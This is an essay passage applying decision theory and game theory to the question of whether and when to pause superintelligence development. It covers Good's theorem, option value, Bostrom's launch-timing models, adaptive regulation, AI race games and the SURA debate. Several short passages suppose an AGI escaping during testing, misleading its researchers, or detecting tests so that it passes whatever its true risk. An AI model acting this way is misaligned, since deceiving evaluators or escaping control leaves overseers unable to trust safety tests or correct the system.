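The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Suppose a government sets h at 0.9 and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. Without further evidence it should halt, because halting is worth 0.9 and proceeding is worth 0.85. Suppose also that a free test gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the AI is safe or dangerous.

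| Result | Probability | Chance of catastrophe after this result | Proceed | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 71% | 4.2% | 0.958 | 0.9 |
| Fail | 29% | 41.4% | 0.586 | 0.9 |

If the government proceeds after a pass and halts after a fail, its expected utility is 0.71 × 0.958 + 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.941, which is better than 0.9.

The general proof is short. Before the test, the expected utility of any act is the average of its expected utilities after each result:

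EU(a) = P(pass) × EU(a, given a pass) + P(fail) × EU(a, given a fail).

An agent who ignores the test chooses the same act whatever the result. An agent who looks at the result can keep that act or switch to a better one. Each switch replaces a term in the average with a larger one, so looking cannot lower the average. It leaves the average unchanged if no result would alter the choice. For example, a test that was right only 60% of the time would not help this government, because even a pass would leave a 10.5% chance of catastrophe and the government would still halt.

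The proof assumes that the information is free, that obtaining it changes only what the agent knows, and that the agent maximises expected utility. A supporter of a halt can question each of these assumptions to explain why a rational agent might forbid research.

The most obvious problem is that the research may create the hazard. To test a superintelligence, somebody has to build one, and it might escape during the test. If the research has a probability e of causing the catastrophe, the test is worth (1 − e) × 0.941, and the government should allow the research only if e is below about 4.4%. Studying how existing models work is close to free information, so Good's theorem is a serious objection to a moratorium that stops such study, but a much weaker objection to a ban on training stronger models.

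Other people may also use what the researchers learn. Suppose the test requires methods that would let somebody else build the same AI, and that if the AI fails the test, somebody else builds it with probability k. The expected utility of running the test falls from 0.941 to 0.85 as k rises from 0 to 1, and the government should prefer not to run it if k is above about 0.45.

Finally, agents who do not maximise expected utility can have their own reasons to avoid information. The cautious government with Allais preferences was one example, and Ellsberg's urn gives another. Suppose someone judges options by their worst expected value and can either bet $100 on "black or yellow" or take a certain $60. The bet wins with a known probability of two thirds, so they take it. A friend then offers to tell them whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the chance that it is black could be anything from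 0 to two thirds, so they would switch to the $60. Before the friend answers, the worst expected value of this plan is $60 (if the urn has no yellow balls), compared with $67 for betting without knowing. They would therefore pay a few dollars not to be told.

Most supporters of a halt think that frontier research is dangerous and that there are safer ways to learn, including waiting, so they don't need such an unusual attitude to information.

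### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% and h is 0.9. If the only options were building now and never building, the government should build, by 0.95 to 0.9. But suppose it can wait for one period, in which researchers will find out for certain whether the AI would be safe, and that the delay costs d. The government would then build in the 95% of cases where the AI is safe and halt in the rest. Waiting is worth

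0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 − d = 0.995 − d,

so it is the best option if d is less than 0.045. In general the option value is p × h, the probability that the news is bad multiplied by what the government would save by acting on it. Weaker evidence is worth less. With the 80% test instead of certainty, the option value falls from 0.045 to 0.017.

The argument depends on irreversibility. If people could undo a catastrophic launch, the government could build at once, watch what happened and switch the system off if necessary, without losing any benefits to delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, established the general point in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land. A planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages, and ignores the better information to come, will make irreversible choices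 too often. This result is consistent with expected utility theory and does not require risk aversion.

The point is less general than people who quote it tend to assume. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked whether the prospect of better science should make people more careful today about something like a pollutant that builds up. For the utility functions that Jones uses, it should only if the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, unless irreversibility itself justifies more care. Above 1, the prospect of learning is a reason to take fewer precautions now, because better-informed people will be able to adjust later. Jones, Growiec and Prettner all prefer coefficients above 1. Their preference would matter for harms from AI that people can correct as they go, such as job losses, but it matters little for extinction,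 because nobody would be left to adjust.

A halt has irreversible effects too. About 62 million people die each year, and a later launch would not bring back any whom superintelligence could have saved. Their deaths count towards d, the loss from delay. The halt still has option value, because its survivors can choose what to do next and extinction would leave no one to choose, but these deaths can easily outweigh that value.

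Yudkowsky and Soares question whether those deaths have to be final. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, they advise the dying to sign up for brain preservation because they think it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. If it works, some of the loss from waiting becomes reversible. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, and very few people have signed up, so for now it hardly changes d for the world as a whole.

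### How long to wait

Bostrom has worked out the most detailed models of the choice between launching now and launching later. He keeps the person-affecting view and the life expectancies behind his 97% threshold. While people wait, each of them dies at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year (one in 40). After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, one in 1,400. The probability that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. Expected remaining life with a launch at time t is

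E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if that is negative.

The formula implies that people should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r) and then launch, however high the risk was to begin with. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer but also exposes people to the death rate m₀, and so to the chance of dying before the launch. At this level of risk, the gain and the loss are equal. The last column of the table below gives this level, and the other columns give the best waiting times from Bostrom's model.

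| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait rises from zero to 9.4 years and then falls again as progress gets faster. Very slow progress barely reduces the risk, so waiting mostly means that more people die before the launch. Faster progress makes waiting worthwhile, but when it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch and a long wait is unnecessary.

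Bostrom then adds discounting, quality of life and risk aversion to this timing model. A 3% discount rate generally lengthens the best wait. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50% and 1% yearly progress, it grows from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, both waits fall to zero. Adding moderate risk aversion about years of life raises them to a little over a year in the first case and more than four years in the second.

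These plans launch AI before it is safe. With all the adjustments included, if the risk starts at 50% and progress is 10% a year, the launch comes after 8.4 years, when AI still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The waits are short largely because of one simplification, a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This rate gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but puts far too many deaths in the early years. The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year, because most people now alive are young enough to survive the next decade. With that rate in the launch rule and 10% yearly progress, people should wait until the risk falls to 6% instead of 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be a little shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's conclusion that most waits should be short therefore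 seems less secure than his tables suggest, even for somebody who accepts his values.

### Counting deaths or counting extinction

Somebody who cares only about humanity's survival can use almost the same rule. Bostrom credits it to Damon Binder, whose 2021 model balances the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of extinction from other causes during the wait. The best time to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at the same proportional rate as the other dangers are reducing the chance of survival. If those dangers carry an extinction risk of m a year and the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of r a year, humanity should launch once the AI risk has fallen to m / (m + r). This is Bostrom's rule with extinction in place of individual death and no danger left after a successful launch.

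The next table applies both rules to an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| What counts as the cost of waiting | Yearly rate | Launch once risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Individual deaths, actual rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years |
| Extinction from other causes, high estimate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Extinction from other causes, low estimate | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

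So two deciders can agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research, maximise expected utility, and still differ by half a century on when to launch. Neither would halt for ever, because the losses from waiting keep adding up. The longest waits also depend on safety research cutting the remaining risk by a tenth every year for decades. If progress slows to a trickle, r shrinks and, under the rule, the deciders should launch sooner, at a higher risk.

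Jones's stopping rule determines how long to run an AI that has already arrived. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth of 2% a year without AI and the option of pausing first, both of which Jones left out. This background growth makes people less willing to use a dangerous AI. In one case the best period of use drops from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer turns the AI on.

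Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring growth of 30% a year. The pause improves welfare only if the planner is not very risk-averse and either has a low discount rate or gets the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of added safety. The largest gain, 3.27% of the discounted value of the whole future, is much bigger than the losses, which are around 0.4%.

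In the original results, when the planner could choose the length of the pause, pausing was best in only a few cases. For instance, a five-year pause cut the yearly risk to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported a mistake in the program, which had found the best pause only among those of similar length, not among all possible lengths. With the mistake corrected, pausing is best in more cases. The mistake is easy to make because a short pause can be worse than none while a long one is better than either. A government could make the same mistake if it judged pausing by trying a brief pause.

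### A stage worth pausing at

All these models assume that safety improves at the same pace throughout. Bostrom thinks it will come in bursts. Until somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can probe the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore divides the wait into stages. In one set of assumptions, risk falls at

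- 5% a year for the five years before AGI is ready;
- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards;
- 25% a year for the next year;
- 5% a year for five years after that, and then 2% a year indefinitely.

The two fast stages together last 1.3 years and cut the risk by almost half. The next five years cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. Good times to end the pause therefore tend to come when progress slows. If the initial risk is 5%, the best pause after AGI is ready lasts 3.6 months, exactly the length of the first fast stage. If it is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the second fast stage. Waiting much longer is worthwhile only if the initial risk is 80% or more.

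If people could also speed through the years before AGI, doing so is often the best choice in the model. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready, launching at a risk of about 10.5%. With the normal five-year run-up, they would launch four and a half years later at a risk of about 9.4%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Because the pause starts only once the system is ready, the strategy gives little support for stopping today's training runs.

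The strategy depends on two guesses. The first is that safety progress will speed up dramatically once researchers have the real system, and there is no evidence for this yet. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught people little is a milder version of the same idea. The second is that an AGI can sit in a laboratory for more than a year without doing any harm. In the model, only the launch is dangerous. If the system could escape, if someone could steal it, or if it could mislead the people studying it, then learning from it would carry its own risks. Good's theorem requires learning to be free, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this requirement fails because of such risks.

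The length of the pause also depends on the death rate while it lasts. If a medical breakthrough cut the death rate to one in 1,400 just as AGI became available, a patient decider with a discount rate of 1.5% who faced an initial risk of 80% would wait almost 34 years. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous and the assumed death rate doubled, pauses would shorten, in one case from 1.3 years to under seven months. Bostrom considers a change for the worse more likely in the short term, since new treatments take years to reach most patients and a new weapon could cause harm sooner.

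### A plan instead of a date

In Bostrom's last model, unlike those discussed so far, the decider does not know the risk that AGI will kill everyone. When AGI becomes available, the risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decider considers all seven equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of passing.

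A test like this cannot distinguish 10% from 20%, but it is good at exposing terrible systems. Ignoring improvements from safety work, a decider who starts with an average estimate of 50% would lower it to about 20% after one pass or raise it to about 80% after one failure.

The best plan specifies what to do after each possible series of results, rather than setting a single launch date. If AGI is available at once, this plan leads to an average wait of 1.4 years when the system's true risk was 1% at the start and almost nine years when it was 99%. Even the safest system has to wait, because nobody can know at first that it is safe.

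Bostrom compares a decider who can test systems with one who has the same doubts but no tests. Testing improves expected utility in all eight of his scenarios, as Good's theorem would lead us to expect when testing has no downside. It can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the average launch comes two years earlier and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the decider doesn't have to wait as long when systems repeatedly pass.

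The improvements are small, at most 3.6%, and they depend on accurate tests. A system that could tell when researchers were testing it might pass every time, whatever its true risk, and decision-makers who trusted the results would then launch the worst systems early. Bostrom points out that decision-makers must also let the results change their plans.

Under this model, some proposals for a moratorium are better than others. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months, regardless of what anyone learned in the meantime. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no end date, but says the prohibition should not be lifted without evidence in the form of a scientific consensus on safety. That is closer to the best plan, but it lacks a commitment to resume when good evidence arrives.

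### Limits that move with the evidence

Economists have started to ask how to regulate a technology while regulators and the companies building it are both still learning about it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be disastrous, and whose dangers become clearer over time. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. The best course is to adopt it slowly at first and faster as years pass without a disaster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose if the technology proves disastrous. Companies that do not pay for all the damage they cause will adopt it too quickly.

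In that model everybody learns the same things at the same time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume instead that a company learns in private, by doing the research, and that the regulator has no idea how much it will discover or how soon. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the company's learning turns out. The solution is a fixed entry fee, no tax as the research advances, and a hard limit on how far the research may go.

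The hard limit is meant to address what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next step in research would bring both the company and society a gain of 10 if it is harmless. If it is harmful, the company loses 20 and society loses 200. The company should take the step if the chance of harm is below 33%, but society should want it only below 4.8%. A few years without incident might lower the company's estimate from 40% to 30%. The company would then sincerely and rationally continue, at six times the risk society should accept. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a hard limit, such as under a simple tax on research, the worst case for society can be arbitrarily bad.

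Below the limit, the regulator should leave the company alone. If a company that pays nothing extra for continuing decides to stop, it must have learned something discouraging, and a more cautious regulator would want to stop as well. If the regulator also learns, the limit should change with the regulator's beliefs. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues similarly allows free use of computation up to a point and prohibits it beyond that.

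In *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026), the same economists, Koh and Sanguanmoo, add the passage of time. They distinguish learning by doing, in which people scale up a technology and see what happens, from learning by waiting, in which understanding improves while the technology stays at the same scale. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can scale the technology back down, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. People need both to discover some facts, such as a side effect that appears only at large scale and only after several years.

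The regulator's best policy is an adaptive ceiling on how far the company may develop the technology. She sets the ceiling at the path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given what she expects to know at each point. The company may go slower than this path but not faster. If it goes slower, it does so because it sees some value in keeping its options open, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society never loses from this. New evidence brings forward or delays rises in the ceiling. The ceiling can also stay flat for years, which amounts to a pause.

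Assuming a finite number of technology levels, they also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. That matters because companies will not take a threat seriously if they expect the government to drop it. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, as long as the regulator takes this into account when she chooses the path.

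This does not prove that Amodei's speed limits are better than a moratorium. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days is the same whatever anyone learns, so it is not adaptive in this sense. More importantly, Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems are about the form of the policy, while the height of the ceiling depends on the regulator's own probabilities and utilities. A pessimistic enough regulator would set the ceiling at zero and wait. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals that might ignore the limit.

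### Whether a halt can end

Option value exists only if somebody can later use the option. In the two-period example, where the chance of catastrophe is 5%, suppose that waiting lowers the payoff by 0.01. If h, the value of a world without advanced AI, is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.985 if the government is able to resume and 0.9 if it never does. Building at once is worth 0.95, so waiting is better as long as the chance of getting stuck is below about 41%. If h is 0.5, that chance must be below about 3%. Somebody who places a low value on a world without advanced AI therefore has to be almost sure that a pause will end in order to support it.

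Two posts on the forum LessWrong took opposite sides on this in November 2026. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on a huge, self-sustaining flow of investment. Investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse of funding like those of earlier decades, and leave only slow improvements in computer chips to drive progress. The author considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

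In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that a pause would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She also thinks it odd for people today to sacrifice a lot to keep their successors from making the decision, as if those successors would be less able to make it.

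The investment argument is a good reason to expect frontier research to restart slowly after a pause, but a poor reason to expect it never to restart. Suppose the price of computation halves every two and a half years. A training run that costs $16 billion today would then cost $1 billion after ten years, so it would depend much less on investors' enthusiasm. Bostrom worries instead that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, its end could bring a sudden leap to much more capable systems, and people would have had no chance to learn from the ones in between. A treaty that also restricts chips and research could prevent the leap, but it would make the restart slower.

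Bostrom has other reasons to fear that a pause would never end. One is that a government could procrastinate, postponing the launch each time the planned date arrives, much as a swimmer who has decided to go in may keep putting off entering cold water. Even without procrastination, the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry. By the time they are old, others have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait. Competition would normally prevent these delays, so the danger is greatest under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

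Procrastination of that sort is a failure to follow the plan, and an expected utility maximiser with a constant discount rate would not do this. The succession of healthy leaders is a better argument, but Bostrom's launch rule weakens it. With 10% yearly progress, a leader whose chance of dying is 0.5% a year should launch once the risk has fallen to about 4%. Such leaders would wait considerably longer than the average person would like, but they would eventually launch unless safety research stalled at a higher level of risk.

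Some past pauses have ended, while others have become permanent. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and within about two years they had resumed most of them under safety guidelines. California imposed a five-year moratorium on cloning human beings in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002. The outcomes may have differed because many laboratories badly wanted to do the DNA experiments, while few people wanted clones. If so, AI looks more like recombinant DNA. But a pause on AI would require a worldwide system of inspection, which no earlier pause did, and the system's staff and powers might outlast the reasons for it.

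The risks of a pause also depend on its design. Bostrom expects the fewest problems when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development would not continue anywhere.

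Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its example did not lead others to pause. Keeping the teams and the income would also address much of the worry about lost momentum. But because the decision to resume depends on what competitors do, the company could have to resume just as its researchers were finding reasons not to.

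The two sides in November were also partly answering different questions. Grace's claim is about extremely long halts, which are the only disastrous ones on the impersonal view, because 50 years is a tiny fraction of a billion-year future. On the person-affecting view, a 50-year halt is nearly as bad as a permanent one, since most people now alive would die before it ended. Someone who holds that view can agree with Grace that humanity would eventually restart and still reject a halt that might last for decades.

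## When no single agent decides

The company in Irving's plan can stop only its own research, and what it should do next depends on how its competitors respond. Governments are in much the same position. The small decision table could include a rival only as a state of the world with some probability. This fits poorly because the rival is also making a choice, based partly on what it expects the decider to do.

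### Two states in a race

Opponents of a moratorium often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, both players would be better off if both held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, built a model to find out when this description is accurate. (Two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

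In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it reaches superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of it. A state that pauses can still get there first, and if it does, its system is safe. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if either of them loses control, since that disaster harms both. Its expected utility is

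P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C],

where s is the chance that its own system would stay under control (1 after a pause, 0.85 after a race) and s′ is the same chance for its rival.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so W is 1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time under one of the model's settings for technological uncertainty. The next table gives one state's expected utility for three sizes of catastrophe.

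| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

If C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 to 0.50) or races (0.28 to 0.06), so both race and get 0.28, although both would get 0.50 by pausing. If C is 4, each state does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. If C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The game changes when C passes about 1.6 and again when it passes about 8.9.

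These values of C describe how bad defeat is compared with extinction. A state with C at 1.6 would rather let its rival win safely than gamble on victory with more than a 38% chance of catastrophe. At 8.9, the limit is 10%. So a government will race if it thinks foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction, but may not if it thinks it could live with defeat.

In the stag hunt, a state also has to estimate what its rival will do. With C at 4, it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 31% likely to pause. Expected utility theory works as usual once the state has that estimate, but the rival is making the same calculation. If both put the chance at 10%, both race, and if both put it at 60%, both pause, so in either case each state does what the other thought more likely.

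Carlsmith (2026) argues for keeping cooperation open in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his example, a country that rushes ahead alone faces a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its rival rushes ahead alone, the chance of extinction is 60% and otherwise the rival shapes the world order. If neither rushes, the chance is 10% and the resulting order is somewhere in between. The country should rush if its rival does. But suppose it values its own order at 1 and extinction at 0. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, while holding back with a rival that also holds back gives a 90% chance of the shared order, so the country should hold back if it values that order at more than about 0.56.

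Carlsmith adds that the real situation could be worse than either game. A government that does not believe in the danger would race whatever others did, and would not want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

### When one state is ahead

For states of unequal strength, Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds, two for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least

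W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1,

and should pause even against a rival that races if C is at least

s × W / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

The leader has the lower thresholds because its rival is less likely to win. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on which thresholds C exceeds. The table uses the same settings as before (W = 1 and σ = 0.1).

| Stable outcome | Evenly matched | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
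|---|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 2.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion requires a large lead. The leader is so likely to win even if it goes slowly that it has no reason to take risks, while the laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption is most common when the rivals are nearly level, but their formulas imply that level rivals can race at higher values of C, while a race is unavoidable over a wider range of values when one rival has a moderate lead.

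Two other changes make pausing easier. If a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold for evenly matched states to keep an agreement falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing without one falls from 8.9 to 5.9. If σ doubles, so that speed counts for less, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. Raising the risk of racing from 15% to 30% makes an agreement easier to keep (0.6) but pausing without one harder to justify (21), because in the model more reckless states also move faster.

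Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see C, the harm of losing control compared with losing to a rival, as high. They point to the 2023 open letter, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it mostly shows that people consider a disaster more likely, and the model keeps that probability at 15%. Governments may also have come to think a disaster would be worse, which would raise C.

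The first table shows that the sign of racing's expected payoff does not determine whether pausing is better. With C at 4, racing is worth 0.20 against a rival that pauses, where pausing is better, and −0.18 against a rival that races, where pausing is worse. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular account of the model by Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is therefore not quite right that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff of racing turns negative. A reader's comment under the same post questions whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all, since its policy documents emphasise cheap models and industrial uses. If the comment is right, the American government may be preparing for a different game from the one it is in.

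### Racing at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about a similar race. In this model, a system of value V is ready to deploy, at a cost of I. It works with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the second player gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

- leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I;
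- follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

Suppose V is 30, I is 10, D is 100, π is 80% and S is zero. Deploying first is then worth 24 − 20 − 10, or −6, and following is worth −20. Each player should deploy, even though it expects a loss. The expected loss from the disaster, 20, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out when they are compared. If D were 1,000, deploying first would be worth −186 and following −200, so each player should still deploy.

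In general, leading beats following if V is above I / [(1 − 2S) × π], which is 12.5 here. Leading has a positive value only if V is above [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π], which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two limits the "suicide region". A worse disaster (a larger D) raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so it widens the region without deterring anyone from leading.

The two models are more alike than their conclusions suggest. With C at 4, two states that race each other are also in a suicide region, since each expects a payoff of −0.18 from racing and −0.31 from pausing alone. But their game has another stable outcome, in which both pause. Tan's comparison has no such outcome because it calculates the follower's payoff assuming that the leader deploys. Tan defends this by arguing that the race has already begun and the rival's acceleration is the default. Tan contrasts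 the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race starts and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan also compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a player who waits survives. In that standoff, the value needed to justify a first strike is [I + (1 − π) × D] / π, which rises with D. This equals the upper limit of the suicide region when S is zero. An AI developer would face the same calculation if its own restraint meant that nobody deployed. So whether a greater danger deters a player depends on what its rival would do, which neither model can determine.

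Roussel and colleagues also rely on a strong assumption to make pausing best whatever the rival does. They assume that a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, and that its safe system then ends the danger. If a racing state always beat a pausing one, the risk would be 15% whether one state raced or both did, and no value of C would justify pausing alone. They acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, in which case even a safe victory would not remove the risk.

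Sharing the winnings helps in both models. In the numerical example, the suicide region disappears if the second player is sure of at least 40% of the value. Tan also proposes making developers liable for harm. Tan argues that liability would deter a developer even though no one could collect damages after an extinction, because the developer cannot know in advance whether a failure would cause one.

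### One company alone

The same dispute arises among companies, except that some claim to be safer than their rivals. Tan shows that a player who believes this is keener to race. If π is 80% for its own system and 70% for the rival's, deploying first adds a benefit of D × (0.8 − 0.7), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With D at 100, this equals the entire cost of deployment, so the player should deploy even if the system is worth nothing. Here a larger D does affect the choice, because it strengthens the reason to be first. Two companies can both reason this way, though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer.

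In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander published an essay called "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander uses the name for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop, their worried employees must quit, and worried countries must restrict AI, whether or not anyone else does the same.

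Alexander supports some halts. An earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, mocks an opponent who keeps objecting to a unilateral pause when the supporter is proposing a mutual one. Alexander's first choice is still an agreement among governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If neither happens, he thinks the careful companies should stay ahead, use their lead to make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

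Carlsmith calls using up an advantage in this way "burning a lead" and contrasts it with dropping out of the race. A company that burns its lead never falls behind, but it gains only as much time as the lead lasts. The lead may be short if everyone has been racing to build one, and Amodei puts the gaps between American companies at no more than a few months. A company that drops out can take as long as it likes, but the others continue.

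Decker (2026) sides with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. Decker argues that monitoring and delay are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped, Decker argues, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company wins the race and 40% if a careless one does, and the careful company has an even chance of winning. If it stays in, the overall risk is 30%. If it stops for good, the risk is 40% unless its example leads to a general pause, which would lower the risk to 10%. Stopping lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a general pause is above one in three.

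Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a strawman, since a company could pause and then resume if nobody followed. Suppose a failed pause cuts the company's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The risk after a failed pause is then 32%, and pausing is better if the chance that others follow is above about 9%. This condition is much easier to meet, so Alexander's argument against permanent withdrawal does little to weaken Irving's plan.

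Irving says a company can define a pause to suit its existing teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. But Irving doubts companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than a simple one, because a conditional pause commits them to acting on ambiguous evidence about other people's strategies. A company that followed Irving's plan would also need such evidence to judge whether its rivals were following it or only claiming to.

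Lifland (2026) proposes something similar for the United States in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. In the stag hunt with C at 4, such a pause would work if it persuaded China that the chance of American restraint was above 31%. A real sacrifice is more likely to persuade China than a speech, but a pause is a smaller sacrifice if the United States can end it at any time.

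Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival may depend on the fallback plan. But Mowshowitz thinks reasonable forms of SURA would probably help even then. One argument for stopping is that each company's research leaves everyone less time. In the example, if the careful company's departure slowed the others enough to reduce their risk from 40% to 30%, stopping would be as good as staying even if nobody followed.

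Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist one. Both rest on the claim that we are the good side and must get there first. Vitalik recommends treating others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. This rule counts against a plan that every company can use to justify speeding up. Alexander can reply that some companies are safer than others, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether it is one of the safer ones.

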